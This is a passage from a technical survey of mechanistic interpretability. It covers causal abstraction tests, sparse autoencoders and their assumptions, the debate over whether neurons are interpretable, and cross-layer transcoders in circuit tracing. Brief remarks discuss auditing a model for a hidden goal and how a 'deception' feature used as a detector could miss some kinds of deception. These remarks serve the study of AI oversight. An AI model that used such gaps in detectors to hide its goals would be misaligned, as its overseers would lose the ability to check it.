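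The more striking experiment used Pythia, a family of language models, on texts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm checks the order of the two names and picks the answer accordingly. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet the non-linear maps reached perfect interchange intervention accuracy on untrained, randomly initialized models of every size.

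These untrained models don't meet the theorem's fifth condition, so the result is evidence separate from the theorem. It is also a clearer warning, because the untrained model gives the right answers only after an intervention. Without a swap, applying the map and then reversing it leaves the activation unchanged, and the model fails the task. The map must therefore have learned to supply the right answers.

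In one of their further tests, accuracy was low when the test texts contained names absent from the map's training texts. A map that has found a real variable should also work for new names, and researchers can check this without knowing the network's true mechanism. Passing this check would still not prove that the proposed mechanism is right, because a more capable map might learn a rule that generalises.

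Restricting the map to rotations avoids the theorem's conclusion, and in the Pythia experiments the accuracy of linear maps followed the model's performance fairly closely during training. But with this restriction, the test assumes that the network stores variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that no pretrained large language model was known to represent a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks can do so.

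Linear maps can also mislead researchers. In *Parasite Features* (2026), a map that combined a rotation with another linear step made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations alone were too restrictive for some tasks. Researchers must therefore choose how flexible a map to allow, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to make that choice.

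### Counting the explanations of tiny networks

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted candidate explanations. They trained networks small enough to let them list and test every candidate. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

A network can compute XOR in more than one way. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Or it could check separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and answer 1 if it finds either. An explanation has to specify which intermediate steps the network uses and which neurons carry them out.

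Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that compute XOR perfectly when the rest of the network is absent. They then looked for ways to label each circuit's neurons with logic gates consistent with their activations, and found about 536 per circuit on average, or more than 45,000 in total. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that could implement their steps. They found 159 placements with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

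As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks with no valid explanation. None of the networks had exactly one circuit explanation.

Some of these explanations are compatible. If a network computes the same thing in two places, both circuits are real, and a method that finds both hasn't failed. The two algorithms are a more serious problem because they have different intermediate steps, yet both passed the interchange intervention test. The circuit test is also fairly lenient, since it doesn't measure what the excluded neurons do in the full network. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring a causal justification for excluding them. Choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation.

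These counts show that a perfect score on these tests doesn't always identify a single explanation, but they don't measure how many explanations a language model has. Apart from the noise added in training, XOR has only four distinct inputs, so there is little evidence for ruling out explanations. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. But the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still contained 3,209 valid circuits.

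Méloux and colleagues also consider the pragmatic reply that an explanation needn't be unique if it lets people predict or control the network. That is reasonable when the competing explanations agree about what the user wants to know, but they may not. Suppose an engineer finds one of two redundant circuits for an unwanted behaviour. Her circuit predicts the network's outputs perfectly, but if she removes it, the other one may still produce the behaviour. She needs an explanation that correctly predicts what happens when parts of the network are removed, even if it isn't the only valid one.

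### When a dictionary recovers the right concepts

SAEs and transcoders make stronger assumptions than causal abstraction does, so they might offer better guarantees. In *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) assume that every activation is a sum of unit-length concept directions, each multiplied by a nonnegative strength. They also assume that the network has more concepts than dimensions, and write ε for the largest overlap between two directions, measured by their dot product.

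The first theorem concerns dictionaries with at least as many features as there are concepts. In this case, an SAE with one feature per concept, pointing in the concept's direction, has a reconstruction error of order ε². The right dictionary is therefore nearly optimal if overlaps are small enough. The bound in the proof also grows with the number of concepts, so overlaps must be smaller when there are more concepts.

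The second theorem applies when concepts are extremely rare. If each is present with probability p, the average error generally shrinks in proportion to p. It shrinks in proportion to p² or faster exactly when the SAE perfectly rebuilds every concept that occurs alone:

D ReLU(Uw) = w for every concept direction w.

Here U and D are the encoder and decoder, as before, without the added constants. Tang and colleagues present this as a condition for recovering the true concepts, but it constrains only the rebuilt activation. Suppose the true concepts are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and an SAE uses two features to copy the two numbers in the activation, leaving a third feature unused. It rebuilds all three concepts perfectly and satisfies the condition, but it has no feature for (0.6, 0.8).

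The dictionary from the first theorem does worse here. When (0.6, 0.8) occurs alone, its three features respond with strengths 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and the decoder adds them up to (1.2, 1.6), twice the correct output. This is consistent with the theorem, since overlaps of 0.6 and 0.8 are far from small. But the example shows that low error doesn't imply recovery unless something else, such as a sparsity penalty, favors one feature per concept. The loss in these theorems includes no such penalty.

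The rarity assumption is also strong, because the proof requires almost every activation to contain at most one concept. If a network has 10,000 concepts and each occurs independently 1% of the time, an activation contains 100 concepts on average. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far their conclusions extend to moderate sparsity.

Even if the right dictionary has the lowest error, training may not reach it. Tang and colleagues prove that in some local minima, solutions that no small change improves, one feature responds to several concepts. Take two equally common concepts, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an SAE that allows one active feature at a time. If the same feature responds equally to both, the best it can do is rebuild each as (0.5, 0.5), with a squared error of 0.5. The second feature is never active, so small adjustments to it change nothing. This gives researchers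 one reason to resample, or restart, inactive features during training. In practice, SAEs trained from different random starting points find partly different features.

### What each SAE design presupposes

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) show in *Projecting Assumptions* that choosing an SAE involves an assumption about how the network arranges its concepts. They describe the encoder as computing an initial list of feature strengths and then, in most designs, replacing it with the nearest list that its rules allow. A ReLU encoder only forbids negative strengths, so it changes (3, −1, 2) to (3, 0, 2). A TopK encoder that allows one active feature changes the same list to (3, 0, 0). These rules determine the shape of the region in which a feature can be active, and a feature can stand for a single concept only if the concept fits that shape.

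With ReLU, a feature is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary. The three concepts above don't fit this, because the last one at strength 3 is (1.8, 2.4), which lies on the line between the other two at strength 4.2, (4.2, 0) and (0, 4.2). Any feature active for the last concept at strength 3 must therefore also be active for at least one of the others at strength 4.2. JumpReLU, which sets strengths below a threshold to zero, has the same limitation.

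TopK can separate these concepts because it keeps only the most strongly activated features. If each feature points in its concept's direction and only one stays active, it will be the right one however strongly the concept is present. But a fixed number of active features suits only concepts that all need the same number of dimensions. Language models appear to represent the days of the week as a circle, which takes two dimensions, while other concepts need only one. An SAE that allows one active feature at a time can't represent the whole circle with two features, and an SAE that requires two uses an unnecessary feature for one-dimensional concepts.

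These limits follow from the encoders' design and hold for any network. Whether they cause errors in a particular model depends on how that model arranges its concepts, which Hindupur and colleagues say nobody fully knows. They report that standard SAEs missed concepts that violated their assumptions, in both artificial data and real activations, and that a new design, SpaDE, found some of them. So an auditor who doesn't find a concept with one SAE can't conclude that the model lacks it.

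### What a certificate for an SAE guarantees

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, ask for less than the true concepts. They want to certify that an SAE preserves enough of a model's ability to predict text. Their certificate is an upper bound on the original model's average loss, calculated through a version of the model with the SAE inserted:

original loss ≤ loss with the SAE + average change in loss + penalty for missing features + sampling margin

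The penalty covers new texts that need features absent from an earlier calibration sample. The certificate is informative if the bound is below the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens. For an SAE at layer 30 of Meta's Llama-3-8B, tested on 10,000 text sequences, the bound's four terms are about 6.2, 0.9, 0.05 and 0.75 bits. They total 7.9 bits, compared with 17.0 bits for uniform guessing. At layers 4, 8, 12 and 16, the bound would stay above 17.0 bits however many texts were tested.

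Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal point out that measuring the original model directly gives a much tighter bound, about 5.5 bits at layer 30's sample size. Using the SAE is worthwhile only as a way to test it, and the test is lenient. At layer 30, the model with the SAE agrees with the original on the most likely next token 67% of the time, but layer 20 also passes with only 36% agreement. The failures at earlier layers may not be due entirely to the SAEs, because the test keeps only the strongest features even if an SAE was not designed to do so.

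The guarantee holds with high probability for texts drawn independently from the same source as the test sample. It doesn't cover the unusual prompts an auditor might use to look for a hidden goal. It also concerns average loss, so it could miss a rare but important change in behaviour.

It also doesn't establish that the features mean anything. When Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept the feature strengths but assigned them to the wrong features, the loss changed much more than with the correct assignment. This shows that the learned directions matter for reconstruction, but as they note, a dictionary that nobody could interpret might be just as sensitive to shuffling. Suppose two SAEs rebuild (3, 4) exactly, one from two features and the other from one. Both leave the model's loss on that activation unchanged, so an auditor can't use the loss terms in the certificate to determine which SAE has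 found the network's concepts.

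## Whether real networks fit the assumptions behind sparse features

An SAE can find a network's concepts only if the network stores them roughly as researchers assume. Researchers usually assume that concepts are directions, that few of them are active at once, and that each feature is a stable unit that would reappear if they repeated the analysis. They also assume that they need an SAE because superposition makes individual neurons unreadable. Tests on trained networks have found exceptions to all four assumptions.

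### Concepts as directions

If a concept is a direction, a researcher can measure how strongly it is present by projecting the activation onto that direction, and can change that strength by adding or subtracting a multiple of the direction. Linear probes, steering and SAEs all depend on this.

In 2024, Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind writing in a personal capacity, distinguished a weak and a strong version of the assumption. He considers the weak version, that networks represent many concepts as directions, well supported, but the strong version, that they represent everything this way, much more speculative. Finding thousands of directions does little to support the strong version, because methods that look for directions can only find directions.

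The strong version would be false if a network used a concept that no single direction captures. In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for such concepts in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They grouped SAE features with similar directions and plotted the activations that each group reconstructed. The days of the week and the months each formed a circle.

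Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle. Along the direction that points to Monday, Monday scores 1, while Tuesday and Sunday both score 0.62. No single direction can preserve the order of the week, because the week repeats and Sunday has to come just before Monday. Two coordinates do preserve the order, and moving two days forward is a rotation by about 103 degrees.

Engels and colleagues then asked language models questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On the equivalent questions about months, they answered 125 and 143 of 144 correctly. In the earlier layers, moving an activation to another day's position on the circle changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole activation. So the models use the circle to answer these questions.

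A circle is a fairly mild exception, because it still lies in a plane that a linear method can find. Dan Balsam, chief technology officer of the interpretability company Goodfire, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that the geometric view generalises the linear hypothesis rather than rejecting it.

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied a more complicated shape in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (October 2025). They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku text with line breaks at a fixed width. To predict the next line break, the model has to infer the maximum line length, count the characters already in the current line, and determine whether the next word will fit. Tokens vary in length, so it has to add up their lengths to get the character count.

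The researchers averaged the model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among these averages, which lay along a curve that bends repeatedly. Storing the count along one straight direction would put 70 and 71 almost in the same place, while giving each count its own perpendicular direction would require 150 dimensions. The curve uses few dimensions but keeps different counts reasonably far apart.

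An attention head compares the character count with the line width by rotating one curve relative to the other, so that they line up near the end of the line. The model then represents the number of characters left and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions. A simple threshold on the difference between these two numbers is enough to predict a line break, for example when four characters are left and the next word has six.

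Gurnee and colleagues tested this account by intervening on the six dimensions, which changed where the model predicted line breaks. They also found that inserting "@@" into ordinary text misled the model. These characters, which mark positions in code diffs, disrupted the attention heads that do the counting.

The sparse dictionary represented the character count with about ten features, each active over a range of counts and overlapping with its neighbours. But a diagram built from these features needs ten nodes, with all their connections, to show one quantity. Gurnee and colleagues call this a complexity tax. In this case, the assumption that concepts are directions reduced readability more than fidelity, and the researchers found the simpler description by studying the geometry themselves.

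Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) reported a more serious exception in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained small recurrent networks to repeat a sequence of tokens. The smallest networks stored a token's position in the size of its vector, so the same token in two positions had vectors with the same direction but different sizes. A method that looks for a separate direction for each position would fail on such a network. Nobody is known to have found the same scheme in a large language model.

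### Few features active at once

Sparsity makes it possible to read overlapping concepts back. In the earlier example, where one number carries two concepts, the best linear decoder leaves at least half of each concept's variance unexplained, according to Shi and colleagues. A decoder with a ReLU recovers almost all of the variance as the concepts become rarer. More generally, the number of dimensions a single linear map needs grows nearly with the square of the number of active concepts, while methods that search for a sparse solution need a number of dimensions roughly proportional to the number of active concepts. With 100 active concepts, the linear map would need something like 10,000 dimensions and the sparse methods a few hundred.

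Concepts that are active most of the time would count against the assumption that features are sparse. SAEs find features that are active on more than a tenth of all tokens, and for a while it was unclear whether these were artefacts of training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* by removing the directions of these features from the activations and training a new SAE on what was left. If training tended to produce such features regardless of the data, the new SAE should have learned them too, but it mostly didn't.

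Some of these frequent features tracked a token's position in the text or its part of speech. That makes sense, because every token has a position and nearly every word has a part of speech. A sparsity penalty makes the SAE less likely to represent such properties, even though the model needs them all the time.

### What SAEs fail to rebuild

If an SAE's only fault were that its dictionary is too small, adding features should steadily remove the remaining error, which researchers call dark matter. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024) tested how well a linear map could predict this error from the original activation, mostly using SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 9B. The map predicted about half of the error vector, and a linear prediction of the error's size explained more than 90% of the variation.

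Larger and smaller SAEs mostly reconstructed the same tokens poorly. The part of the error that the linear map couldn't predict also stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, and it seemed to contain fewer undiscovered features than the rest. Engels, Riggs and Tegmark suggest that the SAE itself may introduce some of this error. If so, a larger dictionary of the same kind won't remove it. They reduced this error somewhat by using information from SAEs at earlier layers, so at least some of it isn't evidence that the network stores information in a form sparse features can't express.

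How much an SAE's reconstruction error matters depends on more than its size. In *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, Gurnee (2024) replaced activations in GPT-2 with SAE reconstructions and compared the effect with that of random changes of the same size. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions 2 to 4.5 times as much. This seemed to show that SAEs were losing something especially important to the model.

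But a random change mostly points in directions that the model hardly uses, so it is a weak baseline. Daniel Lee and Stefan Heimersheim (2024) repeated the comparison in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* with random changes that better resembled the differences between real activations. Against that baseline, SAE errors no longer had an unusually large effect. The errors still affect the model's predictions, but the original comparison doesn't show that they do so more than other realistic changes would.

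### Features that split, absorb one another or fail to reappear

Researchers who treat features as stable units can label each one once and reuse the label in later diagrams and searches. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) hoped to find better units than neurons after seeing a single neuron respond to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

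Which features they found depended on the size of the dictionary. With 512 features, one responded to base64, a code that writes data as letters and digits. With 4,096 features, three did, one for letters, one for digits and one for strings that encode ordinary text. This kind of splitting can be informative, since the researchers had not expected the third feature.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that no size of sparse autoencoder (SAE) gives the right units. When they moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones, some added new information, so the smaller SAEs were incomplete. But the larger SAEs' features weren't necessarily basic. A second SAE, trained on the first one's feature directions, split a feature for Einstein into features for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

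Smith describes how a dictionary can become too large. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes with six features, which it combines. A larger dictionary might instead store each of the nine combinations, such as red circle and blue square. It would describe the data accurately but hide that the network represents colour and shape separately.

A feature can also fail to respond to some of the cases its label covers. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this absorption in *A is for Absorption*. They trained probes to detect the first letter of a token and compared them with SAE features. A feature for words starting with S might respond to most such words but not to "short", because a feature for the word "short" encodes the first letter instead. They found absorption across hundreds of SAEs.

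The sparsity penalty can make a "starts with S" feature fail to activate on a word that starts with S. Suppose the direction for "starts with S" is (1, 0) and the direction for the word "short" is (0, 1). Since "short" starts with S, its activation is (1, 1). A dictionary with these two directions needs both features at strength 1 to rebuild it, a total of 2. If the second feature points along (0.71, 0.71) instead, it can rebuild "short" by itself at strength 1.41. Both dictionaries rebuild every S word exactly, but the penalty is lower for the second, where the "starts with S" feature is inactive on "short".

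The missing cases might matter more in an audit than in a spelling task. If an auditor uses a feature labelled "deception" as a detector, she could miss a kind of deception that a more specific feature has absorbed. She wouldn't discover this by looking at the examples that most strongly activate the "deception" feature, because the feature is active in all of them.

Features can also change between training runs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random initialization. When the SAEs had 131,000 features and were trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features had a match in the other run. SAEs with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the activations rather than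 a complete list of the features the model uses.

That conclusion fits the usefulness standard fairly well, because two different sets of features can both be useful. But a researcher who claims that the model itself uses a feature needs more evidence than one SAE can provide. Shi and colleagues also cite an experiment in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Good scores on those evaluations therefore can't show that training has found the model's own units.

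The features an SAE finds may also come from the texts used to train it rather than from the model. *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?*, a blog post, describes a model that has never seen Wikipedia. An SAE trained on the model's activations for Wikipedia articles might find a feature for Wikipedia's citation style, because that helps to compress those activations, even though the model never learned such a concept. The post proposes a test in which researchers are given five real features and five made-up ones with similar properties, and try to tell them apart without using the data set. If they could, the real features would have left some trace in the model itself.

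### Knowledge without a feature

Even a dictionary that passed all these tests could leave out some of what a network has learned. The "strong feature hypothesis" is Smith's name for the view that a large enough catalogue of understandable features would completely describe a network. If it were true, an auditor could in principle check whether each feature in the catalogue was safe.

Smith objects that a network can behave according to a rule without representing the rule anywhere. He takes this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called such knowledge tacit. In Dennett's best-known example, a programmer says that a rival's chess program thinks it should get its queen out early. This may describe the program's play well and help people beat it, but no line of the program contains such an instruction. The habit results from many other rules working together.

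Smith adds that a network can't explicitly represent everything it knows. A network that plays chess may well represent the board, but it still has to choose a move on the represented board, which is much the same problem as choosing one on the original board. If it looked up an explicit rule for how knights move, it would still need a way to apply the rule. At some point it must act without looking up another rule, and a list of features won't include that part of its knowledge.

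He also thinks that naming a feature can postpone explaining what it does. A feature labeled "Arabic text" might respond only to letters of the Arabic alphabet, or it might respond to grammar too, which would be a very different computation under the same label. Some directions may also have no meaning outside the computation, like a variable that counts repetitions in a computer program. A researcher who looked only at the texts that activate such a direction would probably call it uninterpretable.

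Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) give a possible example of tacit knowledge in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They traced how language models answer short arithmetic questions and found that many neurons together produce the answer, with no general procedure for addition. Each neuron responds to a simple pattern, such as an answer within a certain range, and raises the probability of the matching answers. The individual neurons are still fairly easy to understand, so tacit knowledge can be readable.

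Smith's argument is hard to test, because a feature that researchers haven't found may exist in the network but be missing from their dictionary. The argument is strongest against the plan to check every feature for safety, since a harmful behavior might have no corresponding feature. It is a much weaker objection to other uses of SAEs, and Smith, who worked on them, says they could be useful even if the strong hypothesis is false.

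### Whether neurons are unreadable after all

The case for SAEs began with the observation that individual neurons respond to unrelated things. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who had helped publish some of the original examples, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others had misread them. He wrote that most neurons have one main meaning and that researchers can study them directly.

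His best-known example is a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Hindustan Times describes his new interpretation that the neuron detects pointed shapes. The neuron also responds to pool tables but not to the face of a dobermann. These last two cases are important because people with enough ingenuity can find something in common between any two pictures. A description is more convincing if it also predicts what the neuron will ignore.

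Cammarata proposes that neurons acquire extra meanings through what he calls recursive generalization. One language-model neuron began by detecting "iy", came to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". If superposition caused these extra meanings, a network with too few neurons should combine unrelated concepts. Cammarata trained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that the smaller ones had broader neurons instead, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds of car.

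He and his colleagues also studied language models, using AI tools to examine the contexts in which neurons fired and judge whether those contexts had one main meaning. In Qwen3-32B, they treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles" and estimated that about 90% of poles had one main function, 7% had two related functions and 2–4% were not yet understood.

Some news coverage compared these figures with the result of a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023, which found 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. GPT-4 wrote an explanation of each neuron and then tried to predict the neuron's activations from the explanation. For the 1.7%, the predictions scored above 0.7, which corresponds to explaining roughly half of the variance.

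| Result | Model and sample | What counted as a success |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (2023) | GPT-2 XL, 307,200 neurons | A written explanation predicts the activations well enough |
| about 70% (2026) | GPT-2 XL, 500 random neurons | The neuron has one main meaning |
| about 90% (2026) | Qwen3-32B, preliminary audits of poles | The pole has one main job, often with small related offshoots |

The first two results concern the same model, so the neurons can't have become cleaner in between. The difference must come from better tools and a different criterion, and the figures don't show how much each contributed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who considers the essay important, also warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable.

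A share of 70% measured on 500 random neurons has a sampling error of only about four percentage points either way. How researchers judge what counts as one meaning could change the result much more. Cammarata says the share depends on how many weak activations researchers include and on what they view as one thing, and he doesn't want people to treat it as a precise score.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay's standard is too loose. Several of the examples still look polysemantic to him, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, and he doesn't consider the work "a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

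The disagreement is partly about what the label is for. A neuron that responds to "diy" may quite naturally start responding to "do it yourself" too, and someone who studies training would want to know that. But someone who has labelled the neuron "iy" and sees it fire on "do it yourself" will draw the wrong conclusion. Nanda also worries that nobody can guarantee a complete picture from single neurons. Hindustan Times reports this concern alongside an example in which a neuron for pointed objects has a sinister role only when it fires together with one for socks.

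### Tests since the essay

In November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion to the essay. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many small MLPs (the experts). Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They also sorted each neuron's activations by their role in the computation. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the others, though some were genuinely polysemantic.

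The researchers tested neuron descriptions more strictly than by asking whether the texts seem to have something in common. From a description alone, an AI judge could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. An AI also wrote new texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. In a third test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its activations with ones simulated from the description, which repaired 73% of the damage they considered repairable. That test covered strong activations, where descriptions work best.

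The 95% figure is less impressive for neurons that rarely fire. Suppose a neuron fires on 1% of passages and the judge is right 95% of the time both when it fires and when it doesn't. In 10,000 passages, the judge will pick out 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron and 495 that don't. Only about 16% of the passages it picks will activate the neuron.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts the results rest on. Safety researchers mostly want to explain what models do in unfamiliar situations, so the post recommends testing the descriptions on nonsense, jailbreaks and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. A description that works on ordinary text could fail on these.

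*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the sparsity test to 23 open models. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has many more neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families tested that don't use a mixture of experts.

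Whether that counts as sparse depends on the purpose. As the share falls, a researcher can ignore more of the network on any one token, but 286,000 active neurons are still far too many to read one by one. The 8% figure for the Goodfire model also excludes one expert that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. When they include it, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, though a better way of ranking neurons lowers that to 12%.

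None of this replicates the 90% estimate, which is about meanings and a different Qwen model. By the end of November 2026, inneratom-ai had announced a labelling study to test that estimate but had not published the results.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, approached the question by looking at what neurons output. Whenever an MLP neuron fires, it adds a multiple of the same fixed vector to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. It adds the name "John" in both cases, although the inputs look unrelated. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of sampled cases.

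This is good evidence that some neurons look harder to interpret than they are because researchers examined only the texts that activate them. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), also found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAEs provide. Researchers studying an MLP can therefore reasonably use its neurons instead of training a dictionary, which avoids both reconstruction error and differences between training runs.

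Even if every neuron had exactly one meaning, there would still be superposition in the residual stream. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, but its residual stream has only 1,600 dimensions, so at most 1,600 of the vectors that the neurons add can be at right angles to one another. Most of these vectors would therefore overlap with others, and a researcher would still have to separate them to learn which concepts are present at a given point in the residual stream.

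## The simplifications in circuit tracing and what each one costs

Circuit tracing depends on most of the assumptions that these tests call into question, and it adds several of its own. *Circuit Tracing*, published in March 2025 by Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, describes the method, which diagrams how a language model arrived at one particular next token. Lindsey and colleagues used it for their case studies. Each simplification makes the analysis easier to carry out or to read, and Ameisen and colleagues measured some of the resulting damage. They worked with Claude 3.5 Haiku and an 18-layer research model called 18L, and made most of their measurements on 18L.

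### Features that write to several layers

The method replaces a model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer, as in an ordinary transcoder, but can add to the output of that layer's MLP and of every later one. If x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature strengths at that layer are

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

and the transcoder's estimate of the MLP output y_ℓ is

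ŷ_ℓ = D_(1→ℓ) a_1 + D_(2→ℓ) a_2 + … + D_(ℓ→ℓ) a_ℓ

Here E_ℓ is the encoder for layer ℓ, and D_(k→ℓ) contains the directions that features from layer k write at layer ℓ. Training minimises

loss = sum over layers of ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² + λ × sum over features of tanh(c ‖d_i‖ a_i)

where d_i joins all of feature i's output directions into one vector, and λ and c are constants. The tanh function levels off at 1. It is 0.76 for an input of 1 and 0.96 for an input of 2, so a feature that is already strong pays little extra for becoming stronger. This should reduce the shrinkage that a simpler penalty causes.

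Letting features write to many layers makes the diagrams shorter. Models often amplify the same information in one layer after another, and separate transcoders for each layer represent every repetition as another feature. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer version had a path of length seven containing only Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version replaced them with features at layer 1.

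But the original model does work layer by layer. In the same example, the per-layer diagram showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, and then the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other. The cross-layer diagram can't show this. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the model works this way, the cross-layer transcoder is mechanistically unfaithful here.

The transcoder also leaves some of the MLP output unexplained. The largest one for 18L had 10 million features, averaged 88 active features per token, and had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. A transcoder for Haiku with 30 million features averaged 235 active features per token and had an error of 21.7%.

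### Running the model on features alone

The replacement model uses the transcoder's estimates in place of every MLP output and computes attention as usual. This is a demanding test because errors build up. The first layer's error changes the inputs to the second layer's features, and the transcoder was not trained on such inputs.

With the largest transcoder, the replacement model for 18L agreed with the original on the most likely next token for 50% of prompts. The prompts came from the Pile, a public collection of text, but Ameisen and colleagues kept only those where the model predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence, to leave out easy cases. *Understanding AI from the Inside* omits this filter when it describes the prompts. Agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher, since much of it is easy to predict.

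How closely a replacement model agrees with the original can depend heavily on the choice of prompts and model. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement between a language model with 0.6 billion parameters and its replacement, measured on the study's own prompts. This percentage does not show how well the replacement works on a different task.

Image models make it easier to see what a replacement loses. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs in the image generator FLUX.1 [schnell] and compared the resulting images with the original model's on 512 prompts. The replacement preserved composition, object placement and style but changed textures and small objects. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), an image model performed nearly as well as before when transcoders replaced only its late layers, but worse when they replaced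 every layer for all tokens.

Ameisen and colleagues also tried keeping the model's own neurons and setting weak activations to zero. Transcoders did better on both reconstruction and next-token agreement. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found a similar gap on Gemma 3 4B, then trained a linear map to correct the combined output of the remaining neurons. With this correction, the neurons preserved the model's next-token probabilities better than transcoders did, although the neurons still had much higher reconstruction error. So some of what a transcoder learns improves reconstruction but has little effect on the model's behaviour.

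A researcher who wants to find specific phrases might still prefer the transcoder, although the corrected neurons are a more faithful replacement. The same study looked for units that respond to particular two-word phrases. For 75.6% of the phrases, the selected transcoder feature fired on the phrase in its strongest example, while the share for neurons was close to zero.

### Correcting the errors on one prompt

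An explanation of the replacement model is of limited use when the two models give different answers. The researchers therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt they study:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and save its attention patterns, normalisation factors and MLP outputs.
2. Calculate the transcoder's estimates from the original model's activations and subtract them from the saved MLP outputs.
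3. Add each difference back as a constant, called an error term.
4. Keep the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their saved values.

The local replacement model matches every activation and output of the original model on the prompt it was built for. Researchers can therefore study how the original's answer breaks down into features, even on prompts where the full replacement model would answer differently.

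The error terms guarantee that the local model matches the original network on the original prompt, however good or bad the transcoder is. Suppose an MLP doubles its input, and so outputs 4 for an input of 2. A transcoder that multiplies its input by 0.75 outputs 1.5, and an error term of 2.5 makes up the difference. A transcoder that always outputs zero would also match exactly, with an error term of 4. If the input rises to 4, the MLP outputs 8, but the local model with the first transcoder outputs 3 + 2.5 = 5.5, because the error term stays the same. Exact agreement on the original prompt is therefore no evidence that the local model and the network share a mechanism.

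Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a curve near one point and becomes less accurate further away. This slightly overstates the local model's fidelity, because a first-order Taylor approximation also has the right slope at that point, while error terms guarantee only the right value. In the example, the transcoder's slope is 0.75 and the MLP's is 2.

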